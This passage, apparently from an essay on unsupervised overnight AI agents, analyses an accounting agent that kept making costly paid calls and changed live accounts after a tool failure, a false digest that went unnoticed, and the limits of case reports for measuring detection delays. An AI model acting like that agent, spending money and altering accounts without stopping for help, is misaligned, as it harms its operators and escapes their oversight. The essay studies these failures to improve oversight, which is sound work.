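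This is roughly $3.30 per call and more than four calls per second. If the failure had begun at 23:30 and continued at that rate until a 09:00 review, it would have cost at least $475,000. A review at 07:00 would have saved about $100,000 of that. A limit of 200 calls would have stopped the agent in less than a minute, at a cost of about $670.

Churchill recommends checking such a limit before every paid call. A spending alert arrives only after the money is gone, when the person receiving it may be asleep. The agent should also stop and ask for help when a tool fails in a way it can't resolve. If the agent had only been able to propose corrections, it could still have wasted money on calls, but it could not have changed the live accounts directly.

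Spending limits work here because the damage was easy to count. They would presumably not have stopped the "platform crisis", since a false digest costs about as much to produce as a true one. Overnight agents therefore need both limits on what they can do quickly and a review of what they have written.

### What case reports cannot show

Case reports are good evidence that a kind of error can stay hidden, and they show how someone eventually found it, but they can't be used to estimate how common such errors are. Wu's 22 incidents amount to one every two and a half days, but Wu doesn't report how many jobs ran correctly, and some errors may still be undiscovered. Developers are also more likely to write about a striking failure than about a night when nothing went wrong.

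Case reports also cannot show a typical detection latency, because they include only errors that someone has found. Suppose an agent makes 100 errors on its first day, each with the same chance of discovery on every later day, and the errors stay hidden for an average of 120 days. A developer who writes up the known cases after 90 days will have about 53 of them, with an average latency of only 39 days, because the 47 errors that would raise the average are still hidden.

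Wu's system had been running for only about three months when the study ended, so the study could not have recorded an error that stayed hidden for six months or a year. Wu acknowledges that the true maximum time an error can go unnoticed is unknown.

More complete reports would still help. Wu builds on a proposal for agent incident reports by Ezell and colleagues, and argues that each report should state how long the error went unnoticed and who noticed it. Many accounts leave out one or the other. Meiklejohn gives 48 hours for the concert fault but doesn't say who noticed it. The O'Reilly essay says who found the faulty skills but not how long they had been faulty. Churchill says how quickly the accounting agent spent the money but not who stopped it.

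Both facts help show whether the delay came from a late review or from one that missed the error. A useful report would also say when the first visible sign of the error appeared and list any reviews that missed it.

Better reports would still cover only the errors that someone found. To look for others, a team could recheck a random sample of outputs it accepted months ago against the original records. Any errors it found would give a minimum for how long such errors can go unnoticed.
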